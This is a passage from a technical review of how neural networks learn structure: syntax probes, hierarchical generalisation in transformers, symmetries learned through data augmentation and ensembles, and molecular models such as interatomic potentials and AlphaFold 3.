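The untrained layer mixes information from different words but has learned nothing about language, so the gap between its score and ELMo's comes from training. The tree also took up only a small part of the models' vectors, since reducing the probe's output from as many as 1,024 dimensions to between 64 and 128 did not lower its score.

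The score depends on the probe as well as the model. According to *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, a conventional parser with as few weights as the structural probe recovered 11.1 percentage points more links from English text. The structural probe also ignores the direction and type of each link. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the probe to try to recover both. Researchers still use the original probe on newer models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores it separately for each grammatical relation, such as subject or object, because an overall average would hide differences between them.

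### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe trains on parse trees, so it might learn to parse sentences itself instead of finding a tree that the model has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from vectors that preserve the input.

To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising each word's label. For dependency links, the control task randomly attached each word to itself or to the first or last word of the sentence. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

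| Task and probe, on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The probe with a hidden layer found more of the real links than the simpler probe, but it learned random ones just as well. This supports using very simple probes like Hewitt and Manning's, although Hewitt and Liang did not test that one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still recommends checking selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) doubts that selectivity isolates the probe's contribution, because a model's vectors might themselves help with the control task. For example, the vectors identify the word, and the random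 label depends only on the word.

Even a selective probe shows only that researchers can extract the tree. Showing that the model uses it takes an intervention.

### Suppressing attention to syntactic neighbours

In BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One might attend from a verb to its object, and another from a noun to its adjective. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models from scratch and tracked how well the heads' attention matched dependency links. The match rose abruptly and then levelled off. Soon afterwards, the models improved sharply on BLiMP, a test of identifying the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair. Both changes happened during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 updates.

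The order of events suggests that the attention pattern makes the grammatical ability possible. But among runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, those with more syntactic attention were not better language models. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training:

loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between syntactically linked words)

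A positive λ suppresses this attention, and a negative one promotes it. The researchers trained three models for each setting, each with a different random seed, and compared the averages after 100,000 updates. The table also includes results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which the models were trained further.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
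| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 updates | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the sharp rise in grammatical ability. This is stronger evidence than switching off heads in a finished model, which can do damage merely because other parts of the model have adapted to those heads. Yet promoting syntactic attention made the models worse overall, and suppressing it briefly at the start made them slightly better, although this advantage faded with longer training. Models trained with suppression developed a different strategy at about 6,000 updates. If the researchers stopped the suppression well after that, the usual jump in syntactic attention never came. Chen and colleagues extend Sutton's argument to learned structure, suggesting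 that a simple pattern can hold a model back if it develops too early.

Syntactically linked words are often close together, and Chen and colleagues note that penalising attention between them early in training encourages a model to ignore how near words are to one another. Some of the damage could therefore come from ignoring distance rather than from losing syntax. A useful control would penalise attention to words that are equally close but not linked.

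### Models that had to choose a rule

A model that contains a parse tree may still apply the linear rule. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) tested which rule networks learn when the training data fit both. Their question came from Noam Chomsky's argument that children must have an innate bias towards the hierarchical rule, because they learn it despite rarely hearing the sentences that would decide between the two. Other researchers dispute both the premise and the conclusion.

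McCoy and colleagues generated sentences with a 75-word vocabulary. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether the model should copy it or turn it into a question. During training, sentences like "the dog that can bark will run" appeared only in the copying examples. At test time, the first word of the model's question showed which auxiliary it had moved.

In a second task, the models had to change sentences from past tense to present. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule gives "swims", which agrees with "zebra", and the linear rule gives "swim", which agrees with the nearest noun. Again, both rules fitted all the training examples. McCoy and colleagues trained each type of model 100 times. The table shows the median share of test sentences on which a model followed the hierarchical rule.

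| Model | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2% | 4% |
| GRU, another recurrent design | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| GRU with brackets in the text to mark phrases | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-structured GRU, correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-structured GRU, the same branching for every sentence | 5% | 7% |

Only the network with correct trees preferred the hierarchical rule on both tasks. Using a tree-shaped calculation with the wrong trees was not enough, and neither was marking the correct phrases in the text. The network with correct trees could also learn the linear rules almost perfectly when the examples required them, so its structure biased it toward the hierarchical rule without preventing it from learning others.

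The results also depended on the random seed, with one type of recurrent model following the hierarchical rule on 17% to 90% of the test questions across runs. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require built-in syntactic structure. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), Petty and Frank then found that transformers also preferred the linear rule.

### Long after training accuracy levels off

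In earlier tests, researchers stopped training transformers when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept training for 300,000 updates on the same two tasks. They used models with two to ten layers and ten random seeds for each depth.

At the best depth, average accuracy on the out-of-distribution questions rose from below 40% at the usual stopping point to almost 90% with further training. On the tense task, it rose from below 50% to almost 80%. Other researchers had found similar late generalisation in arithmetic tasks. Most runs at intermediate depths eventually passed 80%, but few or none of the shallowest and deepest models did. This may explain some of the earlier failures, which involved models with one to three layers or with twelve.

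Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a tree-structured calculation could reproduce each transformer's internal vectors. The match was closest in transformers of the depth that generalised best. But the trees that best fitted the vectors came to resemble the correct parses in every model, even those that never learned the hierarchical rule. Researchers can therefore recover a good parse tree from a model that does not use it to form questions.

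### Predicting the input as well as the answer

Murty and colleagues had also trained their models as language models, which learn to predict every token, including those of the original sentence. Models in the older studies had learned to predict only the output, such as the finished question. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five training objectives on English and German questions, passive sentences, tense and subject-verb agreement, with five seeds each.

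Almost all the models scored near 100% on familiar kinds of sentence, but only language modelling consistently led to the hierarchical rule. Even then, accuracy on English questions and tense averaged about 75%, because only some seeds reached 100%. The closest alternative used a similar transformer but ignored errors on the input sentence. Its best average on English questions across many model sizes was 60%, with three of five seeds at 100%, although it matched language modelling on German questions and passives in some settings. A GRU also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when it had to predict every token, so the training objective partly explains why recurrent networks failed in the 2020 study.

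Ahuja and colleagues then searched for smaller networks inside a model by removing attention heads. After 15,000 updates, a model followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of the test questions. Removing one set of heads raised this to 100%, and removing another set lowered it to zero, while the model still answered familiar questions correctly. Both subnetworks usually remained for the rest of training. Because the search used 100 examples of the harder questions, it might, like a probe, have created the subnetworks rather than found them. But the same search failed in untrained networks, and it found no linear subnetwork in a model whose training data included 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits.

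To explain the preference, Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars that could have generated the training sentences for the agreement task. They scored each grammar as follows:

score = log prior + log likelihood

Simpler grammars have a higher prior, and grammars that fit the data better have a higher likelihood. With 120 types of sentence, the linear grammar fitted slightly better, with a log likelihood of −616 against −639 for the hierarchical grammar. But it needed many more rules, so its log prior was lower, at −619 against −367. The hierarchical grammar therefore had the higher total, −1,006 against −1,235. Transformers trained on these sentences followed the hierarchical rule almost every time.

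With only 12 types of sentence, the transformers showed no preference between the two rules, and the best score went to a third grammar, which lets any kind of word follow any other. This fits the idea that models learn the simplest adequate account of their data, but the evidence comes from two datasets and doesn't show that the transformers contain such grammars.

### The sentences that decide the outcome

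The training data in these tests can affect which rule a model learns. In some copying examples, a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "the dog that can bark will run", a structure linguists call centre embedding. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, removed these sentences from the copying examples and trained transformers with 50 seeds. None learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the copying examples had centre embedding, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

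A language model has to predict the verbs in such sentences, where the nearest noun is a poor guide to the verb. This may be why predicting the input matters so much in Ahuja and colleagues' comparison, since a model that only has to copy a sentence can take the verb directly from it.

Qin and colleagues also mixed centre-embedded sentences with simpler ones. The runs that stabilized ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy on the harder questions, and the proportions of the mixture affected how many ended at each. Other runs kept switching between the rules, even though their accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect. An average accuracy of 75% over several seeds may therefore not match that of any individual model.

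Two studies of artificial languages suggest how the tree forms inside a model. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (2024), Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues generated sequences from trees and controlled how far apart related tokens could be. Their transformers learned short-range relations before longer ones, and came close to the exact method for inferring the tree. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) reports a similar order. Its models learned which words could come next by about 4,000 updates and the deeper structure later, and the loss fell sharply at each stage. A structural probe then recovered about 90% of the links from the middle layers.

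### Smaller bodies of real text

Artificial sentences make the two rules easy to separate, but they leave out most of what a child hears. The evidence from child-directed speech is mixed. Ahuja and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mueller and Linzen in which transformers pretrained on such speech acquired a hierarchical bias from far less text than they needed with Wikipedia. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, cite two other studies in which models trained on child-directed speech failed to learn the hierarchical rule.

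DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, put some structure back by giving networks a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. This suits clauses nested inside other clauses. These networks generalised hierarchically from plain sentences, without parse trees, huge corpora or very long training. Transformers with a stack that can follow several possible parses at once did best.

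Yamaguchi and colleagues trained ordinary transformers, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on Wikipedia text, 50 million tokens at a time. They filtered out deeply nested sentences and those in which another noun comes between the subject and its verb. The models then had to pick the grammatical option from pairs such as "dogs on the donkey play" and "dogs on the donkey plays". Models trained on two rounds of filtered text scored 56.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. When half the sentences in the first round were of the kind the filter removes, the score rose to 61.5%.

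When the first round was in another language, the same change helped less, adding 1.7 percentage points for German and 0.5 for Japanese. Yamaguchi and colleagues then used English in both rounds but gave every word a different token in the second. The benefit disappeared, so whatever the models had learned about agreement in the first round depended on the tokens used in that round.

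## Symmetries learned from transformed training examples

Ordinary text contains nested clauses whether or not anyone wants a language model to learn grammar. Designers who already know a symmetry of their task don't have to rely on the data to contain it, because they can add it through data augmentation, with turned, shifted or resized copies of each example. If the correct output should change with the input, they transform the output too. For example, an arrow that marks which way a chair faces has to turn with the chair. The model then trains to reduce

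augmented loss = average of loss(f(gx), ρ(g)y) over examples (x, y) and transformations g

An equivariant model that fits the original examples also fits every transformed copy, so a loss that includes the copies rewards equivariance. The loss doesn't enforce equivariance, because it depends only on the model's outputs for the training examples and their copies.

Suppose the only example is the point (1, 0) with the target 1, and the designer adds its quarter turns (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) with the same target. The function a² + b² fits all four points and is invariant to every rotation. The function a² + b² + ab also fits them, because ab is zero at each one, but it isn't invariant even to quarter turns. It gives 7 at (2, 1) and 3 at (−1, 2), which is a quarter turn away. Both functions have zero training loss, so which one a network learns depends on its other inductive biases.

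### Linear models and large ensembles

In linear models, data augmentation can have the same effect as a built-in symmetry. For example, the model w₁a + w₂b might be trained on a task in which swapping a and b should not change the output. If the training set contains a swapped copy of every example, the weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same loss. With squared error, the loss at the midpoint of two weight settings is never higher than the average of their losses, so the midpoint (2, 2) is at least as good as either. It is also invariant, because 2a + 2b stays the same when a and b are swapped. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) cites proofs that augmenting the data and restricting the weights are equivalent for linear models and for linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions.

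This argument fails for ordinary networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their outputs. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) instead studied ensembles, which directly average the outputs of networks trained from different random starts. They proved that the average over infinitely many, infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant if the training set contains every transformed copy of every example. This holds at every stage of training and for all inputs, including those unlike the training data.

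*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* extends the result to networks of finite width and to random augmentation, which uses a few transformed copies at each step. The proof resembles the shuffling argument for fully connected networks:

1. For each network and each transformation, there is a twin with transformed weights. For an invariant task, the twin gives a picture the output that the original network gives the transformed picture.
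2. Augmented data favour neither twin, so training preserves the relationship, at least on average over the random choice of examples.
3. Gaussian starting weights make both twins equally likely.

For example, if a network outputs 0.7 for a picture and 0.5 for its mirror image, its twin outputs 0.5 and 0.7, and their average is 0.6 for both pictures. The architecture has to allow both networks, so the theorem does not cover a convolution with a lopsided kernel, where turning the kernel produces a shape that the architecture does not allow.

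The average of the networks' predictions is equivariant even before training. Augmentation therefore preserves a symmetry of the random starting weights, and no individual network needs to be equivariant. Gerken and Kessel tested this with a model from physics, a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins whose energy stays the same when the grid rotates by 90 degrees. On inputs far from the training data, a single network's predictions varied across the four rotations by 82% of the typical energy, while the predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

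They also trained convolutional networks on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. The table shows how many rotations of a digit, on average, received the same prediction as the unrotated digit.

| Method | Of 4 rotations | Of 8 | Of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, single network | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Augmentation, ensemble of 100 | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Built-in equivariance | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |

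The ensemble did about as well as the model with built-in equivariance. That model is imperfect for 8 and 16 rotations because rotating a pixel grid by less than a quarter turn requires interpolation between pixels.

### Guarantees for a single network

Most people train one network and use it alone. In *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) summarise what they could prove for that case. Their results concern the set of weights for which every layer is equivariant. In the swapping example, this set contains all pairs of equal weights, such as (2, 2). With full augmentation and very small training steps, a network that starts in the set stays there and learns exactly as a network with built-in equivariance would. But a network that starts outside the set may never reach it, and even a small deviation from the set can grow. This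 is a serious gap because random starting weights are almost never in the set.

Nordenfors and Flinth close the gap with a penalty:

total loss = augmented loss + (γ/2)‖v‖²

Here v is the part of the weights that lies outside the equivariant set, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, the weights (3, 1) are the sum of (2, 2), which is in the set, and (1, −1), which is v, so the penalty equals γ. Under some conditions on the shape of the loss, a large enough γ makes the network approach the set exponentially fast.

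They tested this on handwritten digits and quarter turns, using small convolutional networks that started near the set. With γ = 1, the networks with augmentation stayed close to it, while those without augmentation drifted considerably. With γ = 0.0001, the augmented networks drifted too. To compute the penalty, the designer must work out which weights are equivariant, so a network trained this way has not learned the symmetry from examples alone.

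### A survey of 410 image classifiers

Since theory guarantees so little for single networks, researchers have to measure what they learn. In 2022, the largest such comparison came from Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. The Lie derivative is the rate at which a model begins to violate a symmetry as a transformation starts:

Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(gₜ)⁻¹ f(gₜx)] at t = 0

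For rotation, gₜ rotates the input by a small angle t, and ρ(gₜ)⁻¹ rotates the output back. If the model is equivariant, the expression in brackets does not depend on t, so its derivative is zero. A class label should not change when the input rotates, so in that case ρ(gₜ)⁻¹ leaves the output as it is.

The earlier function a² + b² + ab has the Lie derivative a² − b² under rotation. At the training point (1, 0) the derivative is 1, although the function gives the same value at all four quarter turns of this point. The derivative detects a violation between those turns that comparing the four outputs would miss. To score a whole model, Gruver and colleagues squared the derivative, averaged it over images and divided by the number of outputs.

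They applied this measure to 410 classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and mixers, which use fully connected layers to combine information from different patches. More accurate models had smaller errors under shifts. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks did not differ significantly from the other designs. The results for rotation and shearing were similar.

Convolutional networks had no advantage because their built-in equivariance applies only to shifts by whole pixels. If an image moves by half a pixel, the network's activation functions and the layers that shrink the image can cause aliasing, in which detail too fine for the pixel grid appears as a false, coarser pattern. This false pattern moves by the wrong amount. Vision transformers have the same problem, and the step that cuts the image into patches causes the largest share of their error.

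The architectural remedy of blurring images before shrinking them reduced the error, but larger models, more data and better training methods could reduce it further. A vision transformer pretrained on ordinary images and then trained on rotated digits misclassified 1.14% of test digits. Six published networks designed for rotation had error rates from 0.68% to 2.28%, and only two of them did better than the transformer.

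The learned symmetry was weaker on unfamiliar inputs. Errors were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on microscope images of tissue and photographs of retinas. The increases were similar for convolutional networks and transformers. The 410 models differed in size, data and training method, so the survey can't isolate the effect of augmentation. It also doesn't show how a network produces an invariant answer.

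### Which symmetries a small transformer learns

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, studied both questions in a model small enough to examine closely. Their transformer has two blocks with one attention head each, and no positional encodings. It classifies three-dimensional objects from point clouds, which are sets of points on an object's surface. Each point is one token.

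The researchers used two main datasets. One, ModelNet10, contains three-dimensional shapes from ten categories of object, and they sampled 1,024 points from each shape. They made the other themselves, and it contains spheres, rings, double rings, pairs of separate spheres and pairs of linked rings. Stretching or shearing a ring doesn't change how many holes it has, so the labels in this second dataset stay correct under every transformation in the study.

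For each type of transformation, Santos-Escriche and colleagues varied the number of transformed copies per object. They measured accuracy on transformed test objects and how much the predicted class probabilities changed between an object and its copies. The symmetries fell into this order, from fewest copies needed to most:

1. Shifts, rotations (with or without reflections) and changes of size, each on its own.
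2. Combinations of these, such as a rotation together with a shift.
3. Transformations that change angles, such as stretching and shearing.

The symmetries are ordered by how much augmentation the model needs to learn them, not by when it learns them in training. On ModelNet10, the model needed fewer transformed copies for shifts and changes of size than for rotations. Even with many copies, it remained less accurate and less invariant under stretching and shearing.

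Combinations are difficult even though a model that is exactly invariant to shifts and to rotations is automatically invariant to both together. A model trained on a limited number of copies is only approximately invariant, and its errors can add up. Combinations also have more possibilities to cover, because a rotation and a shift in three dimensions each have three adjustable quantities and together have six. The same number of copies therefore covers them more thinly. Using two or four attention heads instead of one helped only slightly, and the heads did not specialise in different symmetries.

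### Larger transformations than in training

Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained the model on small transformations of ModelNet10 objects and tested it on larger ones to see whether it had learned a general rule.

| Transformation | Range in training | Range in the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° |
| Shift | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Change of size | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

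The objects' coordinates run from −1 to 1, so the largest shifts move an object by more than its own width. For comparison, the researchers trained two other networks of about the same size. DeepSets processes each point separately and adds up the results. PointNet works similarly but has extra modules that can learn to turn every object to a standard orientation.

The transformer stayed largely invariant beyond its training range. Under rotation it was only slightly less accurate than PointNet, although it lacks PointNet's modules for realigning objects. Under larger shifts it was a little more accurate than PointNet and much more consistent, while DeepSets did little better than guessing. All three networks performed well on larger sizes.

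The model needed few copies to learn shifts within the training range, but shifts were still the hardest case in this test. How easily a model learns a symmetry is therefore a poor guide to how far the learned symmetry extends. The test also covers only moderate extrapolation, since an object can move any distance and success at a distance of 3 doesn't guarantee success at 100. It complements the survey of image classifiers, which applied tiny transformations to unfamiliar images, by applying new transformations to familiar kinds of objects.

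### Attention scores under rotation

Santos-Escriche and colleagues then looked for the calculations behind the invariance. For points xᵢ and xⱼ, the attention score is

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀBxⱼ / √d

where B combines the query and key matrices. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product of the two points, which depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. For example, (3, 1) and (1, 2) have the dot product 3 + 2 = 5. After a quarter turn they become (−1, 3) and (−2, 1), and the dot product is 2 + 3 = 5 again.

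The model doesn't need to keep the scores themselves constant. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a point with scores of 2 and 5 for two others distributes its attention exactly as it would with scores of 12 and 15. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that a rotation R leaves all the attention weights unchanged if and only if, for all points i, j and k,

xᵢᵀ(RBRᵀ − B)(xⱼ − xₖ) = 0

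This condition applies to the points in a particular object, so B can meet it without being a multiple of the identity.

In a model trained with 16 rotated copies per object, the attention weights hardly changed when the researchers rotated test objects, as this account predicts. But the values that the head adds up still depend on the object's orientation, so the rest of the network has to remove that dependence before it can output a stable label.

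### A landmark for shifted objects

A model can ignore shifts if it describes every point relative to a landmark, one of the object's own points. Take three points on a line at 1, 3 and 6, with the first as the landmark. An attention layer can compute their relative positions as follows:

1. Every point puts all its attention on the landmark.
2. The value matrix reverses the sign, so the head outputs −1 for every point.
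3. The residual connection adds each point's own position, which gives 0, 2 and 5.

If the whole object shifts by 10, the points are at 11, 13 and 16. The head now outputs −11, and the result is again 0, 2 and 5. This works only if the head chooses the same landmark after the shift. If it switched to the last point, the result would be −5, −3 and 0.

Subtracting the average position would also work, as would subtracting any weighted average whose weights add up to 1 and don't change with the shift. The attention patterns help distinguish these possibilities. In the first block of a model trained on shifted objects, nearly all the attention went to a single point, often the same one for every shifted copy of an object. Computing the average would require attention spread evenly over all points, and a convolution would require attention to each point's neighbours. The head's output also pointed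 in roughly the opposite direction to the vectors it was added to, as subtraction requires. The real calculation is less tidy than the example, because the model works with vectors of 64 numbers and normalises them before attention.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained models that contained only attention and normalisation. These models learned both to classify the objects and to ignore shifts when they had residual connections, but could not do both without them.

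### Normalisation for changes of size

Each block of the transformer contains layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The numbers 1, 3 and 5 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling them to 2, 6 and 10 doubles both the differences from the average and the standard deviation, so the result is the same. Normalisation therefore removes most of the effect of the numbers' overall size before attention.

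The residual connection carries the original vectors past this step, and they still depend on the object's size. In the second block of the trained models, the attention output was longer than the vectors from the residual connection, so the part that depended on size had less influence on the sum. This was not true of the first block. Reduced models without residual connections easily learned to ignore size and still classified the objects.

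The landmark method for handling shifts requires the residual connection, but invariance to size is easier without it. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that such conflicts may be one reason combinations of symmetries are harder to learn.

### How far the evidence for the mechanisms goes

The same attention patterns appeared in models trained on other shapes, and attention also remained stable when several kinds of positional encoding were added. But Santos-Escriche and colleagues did not test the mechanisms by intervening in a trained model, which they leave to future work. The reduced models show that certain components are enough to learn a symmetry, but not that the full model uses them in the same way. For shifts, a researcher could remove the landmark's contribution from a full model and check whether the model starts to misclassify shifted objects while still recognising unshifted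 ones.

Their results on equivariant outputs also suggest that the learned symmetry depends on the data. They trained transformers to predict the direction an object's surface faces at each point, which has to turn with the object. Attention is exactly equivariant to rotation if the attention weights stay constant and the value matrix is a multiple of the identity. The trained models had nearly constant attention weights, but their value matrices did not have that form. The values still behaved almost equivariantly on the test objects, so the symmetry held approximately for objects like those in training but was not a general property of the models' parameters.

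### Averaging over rotated inputs

*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) reports a task in which training on rotated copies appears to fail completely. A small fully connected network must classify points in a flat ring. The two classes alternate around the ring in equal sectors, so rotating it by 1/n of a full circle leaves the labels unchanged. In the version with built-in invariance, the network processes all n rotated copies of a point and averages its outputs.

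Adly counted how many training examples each version needed before at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. With n = 12, the invariant version needed 400 and the ordinary network needed 6,400. Theory for simpler kinds of model predicts an n-fold saving, but the measured growth in the saving with n is very uncertain. Once Adly allowed for variation between runs, the data were also compatible with no growth. The saving also depends on using the right symmetry. With n = 4, a version that averaged over rotations by the wrong angle needed 800 examples, while the ordinary network needed 200.

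A smaller repetition of the experiment added two versions. One averaged the outputs for rotated copies during training but processed a single copy at test time, and the other averaged them during both training and testing. A dash means that the network never reached the target with up to 3,200 examples.

| n | Built-in invariance | Ordinary network | Averaging in training only | Averaging in training and at test time |
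|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 3,200 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | – | 50 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | – | 100 |
| 8 | 800 | 1,600 | – | 800 |
| 12 | 1,600 | 3,200 | – | 1,600 |

Averaging at test time eliminated the difference. This was guaranteed because a network that averages over all rotations during both training and testing performs the same calculation as the one with built-in invariance. Adly notes that the two would differ if the built-in model also had equivariant layers.

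The failure of averaging in training alone is weak evidence about ordinary augmentation, because Adly calculated the loss from the average output over all the copies, whereas ordinary augmentation calculates a separate loss for each copy. Suppose the correct class requires a positive output, and the network gives 5, −1 and −1 for three copies of a point. The average is 1, which is correct, but at test time, without averaging, the network would be wrong on two of the three copies. Ordinary augmentation would have penalised both errors. The ordinary network, which had no augmentation, also did better than the one with averaging in training only, so the mismatch between training and testing is a likely cause of the failure.

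Test-time averaging is useful beyond this task because it makes any network exactly invariant to a finite set of transformations, such as the quarter turns. For example, the function a² + b² + ab gives 7, 3, 7 and 3 for the four quarter turns of (2, 1). Their average is 5, the value of the invariant function a² + b² at that point. However, the network has to process every input once for each transformation.

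### Data and computation in rigid-body prediction

Built-in equivariance could also save computation in training. Brehmer and colleagues compared their standard transformer for colliding objects with one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. They varied the amounts of training data and computation separately.

In the experiments on data, every model used the same budget of 10¹⁸ operations, and the training set ranged from 2 million to 200 billion tokens. With little data, the standard transformer was much worse than the equivariant one. Augmentation closed this gap when the models passed through the same data thousands of times, with new random transformations each time. It made no difference when the models processed each example only once.

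In the experiments on computation, data were practically unlimited and the budget C ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. Brehmer and colleagues fitted these curves to the lowest loss that each model could reach:

- standard transformer: loss = 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: loss = 0.14 / C^0.236

At 10¹⁸ operations, the curves give a loss of about 0.000015 for the standard model and 0.000008 for the equivariant model. The equivariant model had roughly half the loss at every budget, so its advantage did not depend on a shortage of examples. This is possibly because its training searches only among functions that respect the symmetry, while the standard model's training also has to rule out the others. The fitted gap narrows slightly as the budget grows, but the two exponents are too uncertain to show whether it would eventually close.

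The comparison uses theoretical operation counts, but actual training times for the same count differed by as much as a factor of ten. The equivariant model's software was less efficient, so a standard transformer might still be faster to train in practice. The experiments also cover only one task and one pair of architectures, and the largest training run used about a millionth as many operations as the largest language models of 2024.

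## Molecular models without built-in physics

Molecules are a harder test of learned symmetry than rigid blocks. To simulate a molecule, a program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny step and repeats, often hundreds of thousands of times, so small errors can build up. Density-functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, gives accurate forces but is too slow for large systems or long simulations. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network trained to reproduce DFT results much faster. Physicists know exactly which symmetries its predictions should have, and designers have usually built them into the network.

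### What an interatomic potential predicts

The input is a list of atoms, with the chemical element and position of each. The output is the potential energy V of the whole arrangement. The force on an atom is the negative slope of this energy as the atom moves:

force on atom j = −∂V/∂rⱼ

Suppose two atoms behave like the ends of a spring, with potential energy V = (d − 1)², where d is the distance between them. At d = 1.5 the slope of V is 1, so a force of 1 pulls the atoms together. At d = 1 the slope is zero, and the atoms can stay at rest.

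Some potentials predict the forces as a separate output instead of calculating them from the slope of the energy. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this makes them two to three times as fast. But directly predicted forces may not match the slope of any energy function. Atoms could then return to their starting positions with more energy than before, which can't happen with real forces.

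The exact energy stays the same if the whole molecule shifts, turns or becomes its own mirror image, or if two atoms of the same element swap places in the list of atoms. The forces are equivariant, meaning that they turn with the molecule. For crystals, many potentials also predict the stress, a matrix that describes how strongly the crystal pushes or pulls in each direction. The stress turns with the crystal too. Locality holds approximately, since distant atoms usually affect the energy independently of one another.

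Bigi and colleagues estimated how many transformed copies of a structure would cover each symmetry. They assumed that the energy can change substantially when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström (Å), a hundred-billionth of a metre. An atom 4 Å from the centre of a rotation can reach any point on a sphere with an area of about 201 Å², which divides into roughly 20,000 squares 0.1 Å wide.

| Symmetry | Copies needed to cover it |
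|---|---|
| Mirror image | 2 |
| Rotation | About 20,000 |
| Shift, in a repeating cell 10 Å wide | About 1 million |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

A network may need fewer copies than this if it generalises between them, and large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in different orientations. But the estimates fit what designers do. Recent potentials almost always have the symmetries for shifts and reordering built in, while several have to learn the symmetry for rotation. Some also leave out energy conservation, and Bigi and colleagues know of no simple way to teach it with transformed copies.

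### AlphaFold 3 works on raw coordinates

AlphaFold 3 is the best-known molecular model to drop built-in equivariance. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. It predicts the shapes that proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules take when they fit together, instead of their energies. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, described a protein with a separate frame of reference for each amino acid and a set of angles for its side chains. AlphaFold 3 generates structures with a diffusion model that works directly on the atoms' raw coordinates.

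One reason for the change was generality. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains that the old description depended on amino acids, and that dropping it allowed AlphaFold 3 to handle other kinds of molecules. Another review, *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, notes that the new structure module discards nearly everything that people thought had made AlphaFold 2 successful.

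Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, cite AlphaFold 3 as a notable example of the growing interest in unconstrained models. AlphaFold 3's success doesn't show how well it learned rotational symmetry, because its designers changed many things at once and accurate structures are only indirect evidence of symmetry. Interatomic potentials allow more direct measurements of symmetry.

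### A transformer without a cutoff

Most potentials have locality built in through a cutoff, a fixed radius beyond which an atom receives no direct information from others. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) removed the cutoff in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. They used the architecture of the language model Llama 2 without its position codes, and gave it each atom's element and coordinates, along with the molecule's charge and spin. Any atom could attend to any other from the first layer.

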